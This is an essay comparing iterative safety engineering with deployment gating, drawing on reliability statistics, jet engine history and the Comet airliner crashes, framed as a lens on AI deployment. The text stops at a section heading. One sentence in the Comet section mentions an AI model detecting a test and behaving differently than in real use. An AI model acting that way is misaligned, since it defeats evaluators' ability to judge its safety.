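# Iterative Safety Engineering and Deployment Gating: Jet Engines, Airliners, Reactors, Gene Splicing, Driverless Cars and AI

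## How safety is learned and who decides on deployment

Iterative safety engineering means making a technology safer by using it, studying how it fails and changing the design. Deployment gating means requiring some person or institution to examine the evidence and approve a technology before anyone may use it, or use it more widely. Most of the dangerous technologies of the past century developed under a mixture of both. In aviation, for example, engineers learned from broken jet engines and crashed airliners, and governments decided which designs could carry passengers.

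Iterative refinement and deployment gating conflict because many faults show up only in use, which a gate restricts. People have long disputed whether society can leave a technology's safety to refinement during use or whether someone must show that it is safe before deployment. The dispute has returned with AI, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects to become safe much as turbojets did. Much of the careful thinking about this question is older and deals with pesticides, reactors and flight-control software.

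### The loop and the gate

In iterative refinement, engineers build something, people use it, failures occur, investigators find the causes, and the engineers change the design and start again. This loop can break at any step. For example, people may not notice the failures. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five risky technologies, reports that persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate.

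Finding the cause can be hard too, because an accident can happen without any part failing. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during descent, they produced a burst of spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated the signals as touchdown and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, software and engines had all worked as specified, and the fault lay in how they interacted.

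A gate is a point at which someone reviews evidence and can refuse to let a technology go into use, or into wider use. The most familiar kind is approval before sale, which new medicines and new aircraft designs need. Staged permission allows wider use in steps, each depending on the results of the previous one. Drug trials, for example, go from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds of patients and then to thousands.

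Regulators can also withdraw some approvals. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the Texas plant that made it then developed severe ones, the press reported the story, and the agency quickly withdrew its approval. The power to withdraw a licence is useful, but in this case the evidence came from workers who had already been harmed. A moratorium halts a whole line of work before anyone has a particular product to judge. In 1974, for example, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments.

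Whether a new technology is deployed depends a lot on who has to prove what. Morone and Woodhouse describe a range from treating a new activity as dangerous until its proponents show that it is safe to treating it as safe until the government proves harm. American practice was near the permissive end at the start of the twentieth century and had moved a good way towards the cautious end by the 1980s.

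### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A deployment gate can reject a good system or accept a harmful one. Statisticians who test products call the chance of the first error the "producer's risk" and the chance of the second the "consumer's risk". Butler and Finelli use these terms in their NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter threshold lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's. Lowering both requires more evidence, which takes time to gather.

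US drug approval has drawn both complaints. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and it caused severe birth defects, most visibly malformed limbs, in an estimated ten thousand children or more. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved it. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules, requiring companies to show that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to wait for the agency's explicit approval. By the early 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell and others were complaining of a "drug lag", in which useful medicines reached British patients years before American ones.

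The lag makes "producer's risk" look like a poor name, since delays harm patients as well as companies. The patients harmed by delays are hard to identify. Everyone could see the children whom thalidomide had harmed, but a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug usually never knew the drug existed. A regulator therefore has good reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, regardless of which does more harm.

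### What a clean record proves

Often the best evidence available for a deployment decision is a period of use in which nothing went wrong. How much that proves depends on the length of the period. The Canadian statistician Hanley published a simple rule for this in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons. If none of n patients suffers a complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/n. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can therefore be 95% confident only that the death rate is at most about 3%.

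The same rule holds for hours of running. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one failure in n hours with a probability of more than 95%, but a lower rate could easily produce none.

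Testing alone is good enough for ordinary purposes. Three thousand hours without a failure will rule out a failure rate worse than one in a thousand hours. Testing alone becomes impractical for technologies whose failures kill hundreds of people at once, because the acceptable failure rate is far lower. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. One failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

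The standard is reasonable given the size of aircraft fleets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a rate of one in a billion leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of a thousand aircraft over thirty years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. To tell that system apart from one ten times worse, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good one and about a 2% chance of accepting the bad one, testers must continue until they have seen three failures. That takes more than three centuries even with 10,000 copies running side by side. If they stop at the first failure, the chance of accepting the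 bad system rises to about a half. Butler and Finelli add that the budget for testing an expensive system rarely covers more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They find that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it a 50:50 chance of running another t hours without failure. Someone who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must already have expected them before the test.

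Fixing failures as they appear can improve a program quickly and still take far too long to meet the airliner requirement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but at ten inputs a second, the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

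Each round of repair improves reliability less than the last because the faults that cause failures most often are found first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs also introduce new faults, and in some large programs reliability eventually stops improving because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

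All these figures assume that the test resembles real use, which is often doubtful, so they are somewhat optimistic. Very reliable machines do exist, and years of service by many copies have proved it. But the arithmetic shows that tests alone cannot establish such reliability beforehand. The rest of the confidence has to come from other sources, such as well-understood physics, wide safety margins or the record of earlier designs.

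Success with earlier designs is weaker evidence that a new design is safe than it may seem. If a development method has produced ten good systems out of ten, and one starts with no view about the method, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, (n+1)/(n+2), gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next system will be good too. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of a bad system is far above one in a billion, and even that estimate holds only if the eleventh system is similar to the other ten. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. One solution is to avoid needing such an extreme figure. British guidance for nuclear plants told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which forced them to add separate protection.

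### Three older positions on trial and error

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what is now called the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought that a technology's social effects would remain unpredictable, and so advised preferring choices that stay easy to reverse over trying to forecast better.

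The dilemma is real, but it is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article about the dilemma in practice, reports that risk management has gone better where people understood how the harm comes about, even if the technology was new, and where the risk came from research rather than later products. It has gone worse with newly discovered kinds of harm and with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and hard to define.

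The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding proof of safety first was more dangerous than going ahead without it. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky (1979) argued that forbidding trials without guarantees against error would stop everything new, and would have stopped the steam engine, because nobody knows how a new thing will turn out. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people run them and correct what goes wrong, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Trying to rule out every conceivable harm also uses up money and talent that a society will want when something unforeseen happens.

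Wildavsky favoured resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. The letter accepts that one should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and that relying on resilience alone would overwhelm the capacity to respond. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) likewise accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but holds that resilience is usually better. The steam engine suits this argument because boilers burst one at a time, and people were always left to build stronger ones. The argument is much weaker where a single error could use up the capacity to recover.

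Morone and Woodhouse, whom Wildavsky encouraged while they were writing, expected trial and error to fail for technologies whose errors might affect the whole globe, do irreversible damage or stay hidden for decades. But they found that it had worked better than they had thought possible. For example, soon after farmers began spraying pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside, sprayed it and counted the dead bees. By the 1890s, advisers were telling orchardists not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. People also learned from their mistakes with later pesticides, though it took longer and the damage was greater.

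They recommend protecting against the worst errors first, then learning by trial and error with that protection in place. The protection might be a ban on the riskiest uses, a limit on scale, or physical containment, and it should start out cautious. Regulators then test what they can, watch what happens in use, concentrate on the gravest uncertainties, and tighten or relax the original precautions as they learn more. This answers much of what Wildavsky feared, because trials continue. But it requires that someone can identify the worst errors in advance and that some protection against them exists. The two concede that containment is impossible for changes to the atmosphere.

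They set out to explain why the United States had suffered no catastrophe from these technologies, and they allow that luck may be part of the reason. Their evidence is also weak because, by the rule of three, twenty years without a catastrophe, taken alone, are compatible with an average of one every seven years.

How far anyone can rely on refinement, and how much work a gate has to do, turns on four conditions:

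1. Are failures seen? Does somebody notice them early and trace them to their cause, or do they build up out of sight?
2. Are they survivable? After a failure, are there still people with the means and the public's permission to fix the design and carry on?
3. Do their lessons carry over to the next design, or does it differ so much that the old record is no longer evidence about it?
4. Can someone refuse deployment, with enough information to judge and enough independence to make the refusal stick?

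## The turbojet: from engines that lasted hours to certified ones

The turbojet first ran in 1937 and carried its first fare-paying passengers in 1952, in the Comet airliner. In between, it served almost entirely in military aircraft. Engineers recorded its failures in unusual detail, so most of its faults can be traced from the first breakage to the rule or repair that dealt with them.

### How the engine works and why it breaks

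A turbojet takes in air at the front. A compressor, which is a spinning wheel or a series of bladed discs, squeezes the air to several times its original pressure. Fuel burns continuously in the compressed air, and the hot gas spins a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor through a shared shaft. The gas then leaves at the back as a fast jet and pushes the engine forward.

The turbine blades work in the harshest conditions. In the engines of 1944, they sat in gas at about 775°C, hot enough to make steel glow, while the rotation pulled them outwards. Metal under a steady load at such temperatures slowly stretches (creep) and eventually breaks. Blades also vibrate, because each one gets a small push whenever it passes a strut or a combustion chamber. If the pushes come at the blade's natural frequency, the vibration builds up (resonance) until repeated bending cracks the metal (fatigue).

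Every start strains the disc that carries the blades, because its rim heats up faster than its centre. If the disc bursts, the pieces can go straight through the engine casing. The intake can also suck in birds, stones and forgotten tools.

### From Griffith's theory to the first flights

The turbojet is a type of gas turbine, which engineers had been building since about 1900 with poor results. Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* describes a large French machine of 1905 that used nearly all its power to drive its own compressor. Designers did not understand how air flowed over compressor blades. In 1926 A. A. Griffith, a scientist at the British government's aviation research centre, published a theory that treated each blade as a small wing, which made it possible to design efficient blades.

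In 1929, Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, thought of using a gas turbine to produce a jet. The Air Ministry turned the idea down on the advice of Griffith, who was pursuing a more complicated engine. Whittle filed for a patent in January 1930 and let it lapse in 1935, when the ministry would not pay the £5 renewal fee.

Whittle's small company, Power Jets, ran its first engine in April 1937. Several times the engine sped up to 8,000 revolutions a minute with the fuel valve shut, while patches of the combustion chamber glowed red. The team eventually worked out that earlier tests of the fuel pump had left a pool of fuel in the bottom of the chamber. The company could not afford to test components separately, so it learned about them by running whole engines. The second version failed after four hours. A turbine disc failed in February 1941 after 168 hours, and later engines held their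 blades differently. Another model howled at 14,000 revolutions a minute because its compressor wheel resonated, and even a short run at that speed would crack the wheel.

Some failures had obscure causes. When one engine began to break turbine blades, the cracks appeared sometimes at the root, sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the tip, which did not look like ordinary fatigue. Whittle suspected that a temperature probe three feet behind the turbine was disturbing the gas flow. The team removed it and the failures stopped. Finding this out on a test stand took months and destroyed engines, but the engineers had the wreckage at hand and could change one thing and try again.

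The first jet flight took place in Germany on 27 August 1939 and lasted six minutes. Hans von Ohain, a young physicist working for the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, designed the engine. An aircraft with Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941.

### The Jumo 004

The first mass-produced turbojet was the Jumo 004, which Junkers made for the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter. Its chief designer, Anselm Franz, deliberately set modest goals because he feared that an early failure would get the project cancelled. The first version, the 004A, relied on nickel, cobalt and molybdenum, which Germany could not spare. For the production version, the 004B, Junkers made the hot metal parts, including the combustion chambers, from mild steel coated with aluminium to resist oxidation. Later engines had hollow, air-cooled blades of a low-nickel alloy, and each engine contained less than five pounds of chromium.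 The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* puts production at more than 5,000 engines by May 1945, and Meher-Homji puts it at about 6,000.

These engines did not last long. HistoryNet, a popular history site, reports that at the end of the war the average Me 262 engine needed an overhaul after 10 hours and replacement after 25. The 10-hour figure is doubtful, since a more scholarly estimate gives 25 hours between overhauls, compared with 150 for the Welland, the British production engine of the same year. A short engine life mattered less in that war than it would to an airline. On the Eastern Front in 1942, the average Messerschmitt Bf 109, a piston-engined fighter, flew about 65 hours before the Luftwaffe lost it or wrote it off.

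Historians disagree about why Germany accepted such engines. Giffard argues in *Making Jet Engines in World War II* that it built jets largely to replace more expensive piston engines. Budrass (2018), in *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*, a critical review of that book, replies that the German air ministry had taken a strong interest in jets since 1939. Either way, the Jumo's short life reflects shortages and haste as well as ignorance, so the Welland probably better shows what engineers knew how to do in 1944.

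The Jumo's best-documented fault did come from a gap in understanding. In the summer of 1943, turbine blades began to break at full speed. Franz had a professional musician stroke the blades with a violin bow and judge their natural frequency by ear. At a conference that December, government, industry and university experts argued about faulty material, grain size and manufacturing tolerances. Max Bentele, a vibration specialist from Heinkel's engine company, told them these were secondary and the cause was resonance.

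The engine had six combustion chambers, so each turbine blade received six pushes per turn, and three struts behind the turbine reinforced them. At 9,000 revolutions a minute, or 150 a second, each blade received 900 pushes a second, and near full speed the frequency of the pushes matched the frequency at which the blades naturally bent. Junkers raised the blades' natural frequency by tapering them more and shortening them by a millimetre. The company also cut the engine's top speed to 8,700 revolutions a minute, which reduced the pushes to 870 a second.

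The 004A avoided this problem because its blades resonated only above its operating speeds. The 004B ran slightly faster and hotter, and hot metal is less stiff, so the resonance fell within its operating range. The 004A's record was therefore no evidence about blade resonance in the 004B, even though the 004B was developed directly from it.

Pilots bore much of the risk while engineers fixed such problems. On the Me 262's first jet-powered flight, in March 1942, both of its early BMW jet engines failed, and the test pilot landed using a piston engine that Messerschmitt had kept in the aircraft. Later pilots had no such backup. In 1943 the German procurement chief ordered series production, with the first hundred aircraft going to special units that would identify their faults while flying them in combat.

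One fault was that pushing the throttle forward quickly, as a pilot could with a piston engine, might put out the flame. Walter Krupinski, who flew the jet in 1945, told an interviewer that many of the pilots killed in it had probably died that way, and that the others learned to open the throttle slowly. Alfred Schreiber, whom HistoryNet calls the first jet ace, died in November 1944 after an engine flamed out on take-off. The ministry that wanted the fighters also decided when they were ready, and the pilots could hardly refuse to fly them.

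### What the American review found

By the mid-1950s the US armed forces had extensive records of jet engine failures. NACA, the government's aeronautics research agency and the forerunner of NASA, studied these records and issued a classified report in 1956. *NASA Research Bearing on Jet Engine Reliability* (Manson, Ault and Pinkel, 1959) presented the main findings and newer research to the civil industry as the first American jet airliners entered service.

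They warned that experience with piston engines could mislead. Mechanics were used to parts that wore by rubbing or cracked at ordinary temperatures, and now had to learn about parts that wore out from heat. Objects sucked into the engine, which had been no problem for piston engines, were the most common reason for sending a jet engine to overhaul. They included pebbles that a small whirlwind under the intake had lifted off the runway, and screws and rivets from the engine itself. In one engine type, investigators could not identify 69% of the objects. The fuel control system caused more flight accidents than any other engine component.

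Even counting failures properly was difficult. Suppose that one engine in a hundred breaks down after ten hours and the other ninety-nine keep running. An analyst who averages only the engines that have come in for overhaul will report an average life of ten hours. Overhaul records could also make an engine look more reliable than it was. One type typically ran 480 hours between overhauls in ordinary use and 2,500 hours with a command that did every repair it could at its own bases, but in both cases the typical engine first had to come off the aircraft after about 200 hours.

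Creep made ordinary inspection unreliable. For one common alloy, a 5% drop in temperature made the metal last ten times as long, so small differences in running conditions could greatly change a blade's life. Even blades in the same wheel failed at very different times. In one experiment, researchers ran a turbine wheel, replacing each blade that broke, until all the original blades had failed. The first broke after about 180 hours and the last after almost 600. An inspection at 150 hours would have found no failures, but by 300 hours almost half the blades would have broken. Measuring how much a blade had stretched helped little, because the stretching was concentrated in one short section. Nobody could tell in advance whether a blade would last 200 hours or 600, so Manson and colleagues advised replacing the whole set on a schedule, even though this meant discarding blades that could have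 run longer.

In one engine type, routine inspections also missed cracks that started in a part of the disc's rim covered by the blades. Researchers found them by repeatedly taking test engines apart. When inspectors then removed the blades from engines in service, they rejected a large percentage of discs that would previously have passed. Manson and colleagues thought this had "undoubtedly saved many lives".

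They recommended different precautions depending on how the chance of failure changed with age. Manufacturing flaws tend to show up early, so a trial run can catch many of them. A stone can hit an engine of any age, so replacing old parts doesn't prevent this kind of damage. Instead, the damage has to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find it before the part fails. Creep and fatigue become more likely with use, so parts subject to them have to be replaced before they fail.

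To find out how much time there was, they wanted manufacturers to keep some engines running on the ground, perhaps 500 hours ahead of the oldest ones in service. Airlines would also raise the limit on running hours in stages, taking apart the first engines to reach, say, 800 hours and letting the whole fleet run to 900 only after a group of engines had passed inspection at that age. Manufacturers had so far run ground engines ahead of the fleet for only a few models. These tests reproduced the ageing failures seen in service, but in one case they missed a stall at high altitude that had melted turbine blades.

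*American Airlines Experience With Turbojet/Turbofan Engines*, a 1962 engineering paper, reports that the time between overhauls of the airline's first jet engines rose from 800 to 2,100 hours. The US military had already flown the same basic engine for years, so its crews had encountered many of the faults before passengers did. The airline's next engines were turbofans, which add a large fan at the front. They had new problems because they used new materials and ran at higher thrust and temperature.

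### Lessons as rules

Regulators turned much of this experience into tests that a new engine must pass before it can carry passengers. In the United States, these tests are in Part 33 of the federal aviation regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. A typical engine must run for 150 hours on a test stand, much of it at or near its limits. Engineers then take it apart and examine it.

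The manufacturer also has to show what happens when birds go into the engine. After taking in several medium-sized birds, the engine must keep producing at least three-quarters of its thrust. After one large bird it may stop, but it must not catch fire or throw out dangerous fragments. The FAA began work on standards for bird strikes after a Lockheed Electra, a propeller airliner with turbine engines, hit a flock of starlings while leaving Boston in October 1960 and crashed, killing 62 people. The standards cover only the kinds of bird strike they specify. In 2009 an Airbus leaving New York lost almost all thrust in both engines after hitting Canada geese about twice as heavy as the largest bird in its engines' certification test, and had to land on the Hudson River.

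In another test the manufacturer releases a blade at full speed, usually with a small explosive charge. The casing must hold the debris, and the engine must not catch fire or break away from its mountings. No practical casing can hold a burst disc, because the fragments carry too much energy. The rules therefore require manufacturers to calculate how many flights a disc can safely make, and airlines to scrap it when it reaches that number, even if it looks sound. The NASA paper had urged this kind of scheduled replacement, which is now a legal requirement.

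### A flaw in the metal

A disc's calculated life depends on the quality of its metal. Pratt & Whitney makes some of its discs by compacting fine nickel-alloy powder, and a speck of contamination in the powder can start a crack deep inside the finished disc. In March 2020 one of these discs burst in the turbine of an older type of engine as an Airbus A321 was taking off. In December 2022 a compressor rotor broke in one of the company's newer geared turbofans on an Airbus A320neo. Both aircraft abandoned their take-offs. The FAA attributed the second failure to a flaw in the powdered metal similar to one seen before.

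In July 2023 RTX, Pratt & Whitney's parent company, announced that the problem could affect geared turbofans built between late 2015 and 2021. The FAA ordered inspections. That September RTX said it would have to take 600 to 700 more engines off aircraft than it had planned, and it expected an average of about 350 aircraft to be grounded from 2024 through 2026. It estimated the total cost to the manufacturer and its partners at six to seven billion dollars.

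The engine had passed its certification tests in 2014, but those tests were poorly suited to finding this problem. They examined the design using a handful of engines, while the flaw was in the manufacture of some later parts. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 sound discs to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in a hundred is bad. A crack may also need thousands of flights to grow, and a 150-hour test is too short to reveal it. The wider safety system worked better, because two failures on the runway led investigators to the hidden flaw in hundreds of engines, and the regulator could require inspections before it caused a fatal crash. Airlines still lost a lot of money because the flaw was not found sooner.

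### What an engineer could have said in 1930

LeCun's comparison with AI raises the question of how much of this anyone could have known in advance. In 1920 the answer was probably not much, because few people study the safety of a machine they do not expect to fly. In 1919 the Air Ministry had asked W. J. Stern to report on gas turbines for aircraft, and Stern had concluded that they were not feasible. Stern's calculation assumed the weights of industrial machinery, including 1,250 pounds for fuel pumps and drive gears.

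By 1930 engineers had more knowledge to draw on. Research on high-speed airflow had suggested that propellers would become very inefficient at high speeds, which gave engineers a reason to want a different engine, according to Budrass's summary of earlier work by the historian Edward Constant. Steam turbines had also been in wide use for decades. Aurel Stodola's textbook on them, first published in 1903 and later read by Whittle, covered the stresses in spinning parts, the speeds at which shafts vibrate dangerously and the danger of running too fast. In 1924 Wilfred Campbell of General Electric published a way to chart the speeds at which a turbine wheel would resonate, and Whittle's team later used such charts. Metallurgists had also begun to measure creep.

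A well-read engineer in 1930 could therefore have predicted that turbojet discs might burst, that blades would crack if they resonated and that hot metal would slowly give way. The same engineer could have recommended keeping running speeds away from resonances, limiting temperatures and guarding against overspeed. That advice would have been good, but not enough to prevent the Jumo's blade failures, since a room full of turbine experts was still arguing about their cause in 1943. Established theory could also mislead. An 1869 analysis of spinning shafts by William Rankine convinced designers that a shaft could not run above its first critical speed, the lowest speed at which it vibrates dangerously, until builders of steam turbines showed around 1892 that it could.

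Other failures would have been much harder to foresee from experience with steam turbines. A jet engine can suck in birds and runway pebbles, while a steam turbine takes in only steam through a pipe. Unlike a steam turbine, a jet engine also has a flame inside that a pilot can put out with the throttle, and it has to work at 35,000 feet. Operators could warm up a steam turbine slowly, but military jets started fast, and NASA's tests found that starting did more than anything else to crack turbine blades.

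The engineer could have roughly estimated the worst damage a failure would do, though. A failing engine might destroy an aircraft and kill people on board or underneath, but other aircraft and other engineers would remain. Predicting how many hours an engine would last was harder, partly because it depended on alloys that did not yet exist. Whittle's engines began using Nimonic 80, one of the most important of these alloys, only during the war.

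## The Comet: a test that gave the wrong answer

A fault in the cabin, not the engines, caused the crashes that grounded the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1954. To make good use of its engines, the Comet cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. People cannot breathe air that thin, so the cabin was kept at up to 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, a difference about 50% greater than usual. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin once, and its aluminium skin was less than a millimetre thick.

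Engineers had studied metal fatigue for about a century by then, but aircraft designers worried mainly about wings, which gusts bend many times on every flight. A cabin goes through only one large pressure change per flight, or about 10,000 in the working life de Havilland planned for the Comet.

### What de Havilland tested

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company built a 26-foot front section of the cabin, with windows, hatches and a door. It pressurised this section to well above working pressure about 30 times, and to slightly above working pressure 2,000 times.

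De Havilland expected that a cabin that survived twice its normal working pressure would be safe from fatigue as well as from bursting. So did the Air Registration Board, which wrote the technical rules and advised the government on which aircraft were airworthy.

The Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952. Soon afterwards, specialists began to doubt that strength tests were enough, and officials drafted rules for repeated pressure tests. In July 1953 de Havilland went back to the same front section and pressurised it about 16,000 more times, until the skin failed from fatigue at the corner of a window. No Comet had made more than about 800 flights when this test began, so the company concluded that the cabin was safe by a wide margin. The test had revealed the right kind of weak point but greatly overestimated how long a cabin would last. Within months, two Comets broke up, one after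 1,290 flights and the other after 900.

### How an overload lengthened the cabin's life

Pressure stretches the skin of a cabin. The metal beside an opening has to carry the load that the missing metal would have carried, and the stress is highest at the corners. De Havilland calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, less than half of the roughly 65,000 at which the alloy breaks. But that figure was an average over two or three inches. Later measurements suggested about 43,000 at the edge, and rivet and bolt holes near the corners created further peaks in stress.

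At double pressure, the stress at the edge should have reached about 86,000 pounds per square inch, more than the metal could bear. But the alloy is ductile, so the overloaded patches stretched permanently instead of breaking, and the metal around them took up some of the load. When the engineers let the pressure out, the surrounding skin sprang back to its original size and squeezed the stretched patches. Each later pressurisation at ordinary pressure had to overcome that squeeze before it could pull on the patches, so the peak stress was lower than in a new cabin, and the metal could survive many more cycles.

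No Comet in service had been taken to double pressure, so none had this protection. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a page of lessons from the accidents, emphasises cold-working, in which stretching changes the metal's properties. The court of inquiry emphasised the change in stress, and called it at least a partial explanation. The test section also had fewer windows than a real cabin, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end close to them. The court's advisers could not say whether the bulkhead made the section stronger or weaker.

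De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the inquiry he had known an overload might lengthen the section's life, but thought 16,000 cycles left enough margin to cover the effect. The court found this reasonable given what engineers knew then. The safety argument was still weak, because nobody had measured the size of the effect.

A single specimen was also weak evidence. At high stress, the fatigue lives of structures built to the same drawings can differ by a factor of nine or more. If the test section, which survived 18,000 pressurisations in all, was one of the strongest, the weakest Comet might have lasted only 2,000 flights even without the effect of the overload.

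De Havilland's test had poor test relevance, meaning it did not resemble real use in the ways that determined whether the cabin would fail. Running more cycles on the same section would not have helped. Similarly, repeating a test does little good if an AI model detects it and behaves differently than in real use.

### Ten weeks on the ground

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, about twenty minutes after leaving Rome, and all 35 people on board died. Two months earlier its cabin had passed a test at 1.33 times working pressure. Its owner, the state airline British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), immediately stopped its Comet passenger flights. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board then looked for possible causes.

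The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. It also considered vibrating control surfaces, faulty controls, gusts, defective window panels and fatigue in the wings. Engineers modified the aircraft to guard against these possibilities. They put steel plate around the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, although there was no record of that happening. They did nothing about fatigue in the cabin, because de Havilland's test seemed to have ruled it out. The test had first made the Comet look safe, and then led investigators to overlook the real cause.

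The Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation, who could have kept the Comets on the ground, asked for advice. Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, replied that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The government's Air Safety Board, of which Brabazon was also a member, recommended a return to normal service, although it admitted that it could not rule out a hidden cause shared with an earlier Comet crash, in a storm near Calcutta in 1953.

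Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up after leaving Rome, this time near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. BOAC again stopped flying Comets, and by 12 April the minister had withdrawn the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

The court blamed nobody for the decision to resume flights. It pointed out that no country normally grounded a whole type of aircraft after one unexplained accident. But the minister's advisers were not very independent of one another, and they all relied on the same misleading test. They also gave their advice while much of the Elba wreckage, including the piece that later revealed the cause, was still on the seabed.

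### The tank and the wreckage

The government then asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough, to investigate. On 18 April the director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin. The staff put a used Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They pumped extra water into the cabin again and again to imitate the pressure of repeated flights, while bending the wings to imitate gusts. A cabin filled with compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb, but water hardly compresses, so a burst would be mild and leave the evidence intact.

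G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, or 3,060 in all, the cabin split at the corner of an escape hatch. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports that this had happened by 24 June, less than ten weeks after Hall's decision. The Comets had been grounded for about ten weeks after the Elba crash, but nobody ran such a test then. Hall had exceptional resources and the urgency of a second disaster, but the comparison suggests that a test begun in January could have produced the right evidence.

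Even this test was somewhat easier on the aircraft than real service, because it left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. Percy Walker, who ran the structures department at Farnborough, thought that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service. *Comet Inquiry* (1954), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, records that when a lawyer for the pilots' association asked Walker what maximum safe life the result implied, he replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all."

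Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. He thought it unlikely that two aircraft would both fail at around 1,000 flights if a typical life was about 3,000. His objection was fair, because one tank test could not show what was typical. Walker replied that the three results were well within the normal range for highly stressed structures.

The wreckage gave separate evidence that the cabin had burst first. Paint and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had struck them while the wings were still intact. The investigators reasoned that the burst might have thrown other pieces clear, so they extended the search back along the flight path towards Rome. In August they received a piece of the cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat had found. The piece had signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of an opening. The Naples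 aircraft lay too deep to recover, so investigators could only infer the cause of that crash from the similar circumstances.

### Were the passenger windows to blame?

The Elba aircraft probably began to fail at an opening in the roof that held radio direction-finding aerials, and G-ALYU failed at an escape hatch. People often blame the Comet crashes on square passenger windows, but the windows were roughly rectangular, with corners rounded to a radius of three inches.

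The passenger windows were also weak. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a later tank test on another Comet, which reached 11,319 pressurisations including those in service. The first crack appeared at a passenger window after 5,248, and by 8,941 all six windows in the centre section had cracked. Every crack started at a rivet hole near a corner rather than at the edge of an opening. The rivets attached a reinforcing frame, so the reinforcement had itself created weak points. Rounder windows alone would not have removed them, and de Havilland also planned to use thicker skin in later Comets.

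That test applied cabin pressure without bending the wings, and the first failure took about twice as many cycles as in G-ALYU. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that simplified tests tend to overstate how long an aircraft will last. They also found that about 90% of a crack's life had passed by the time it was a quarter of an inch long, so inspectors who waited for visible cracks would have had little time to act.

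### From safe-life to damage-tolerant design

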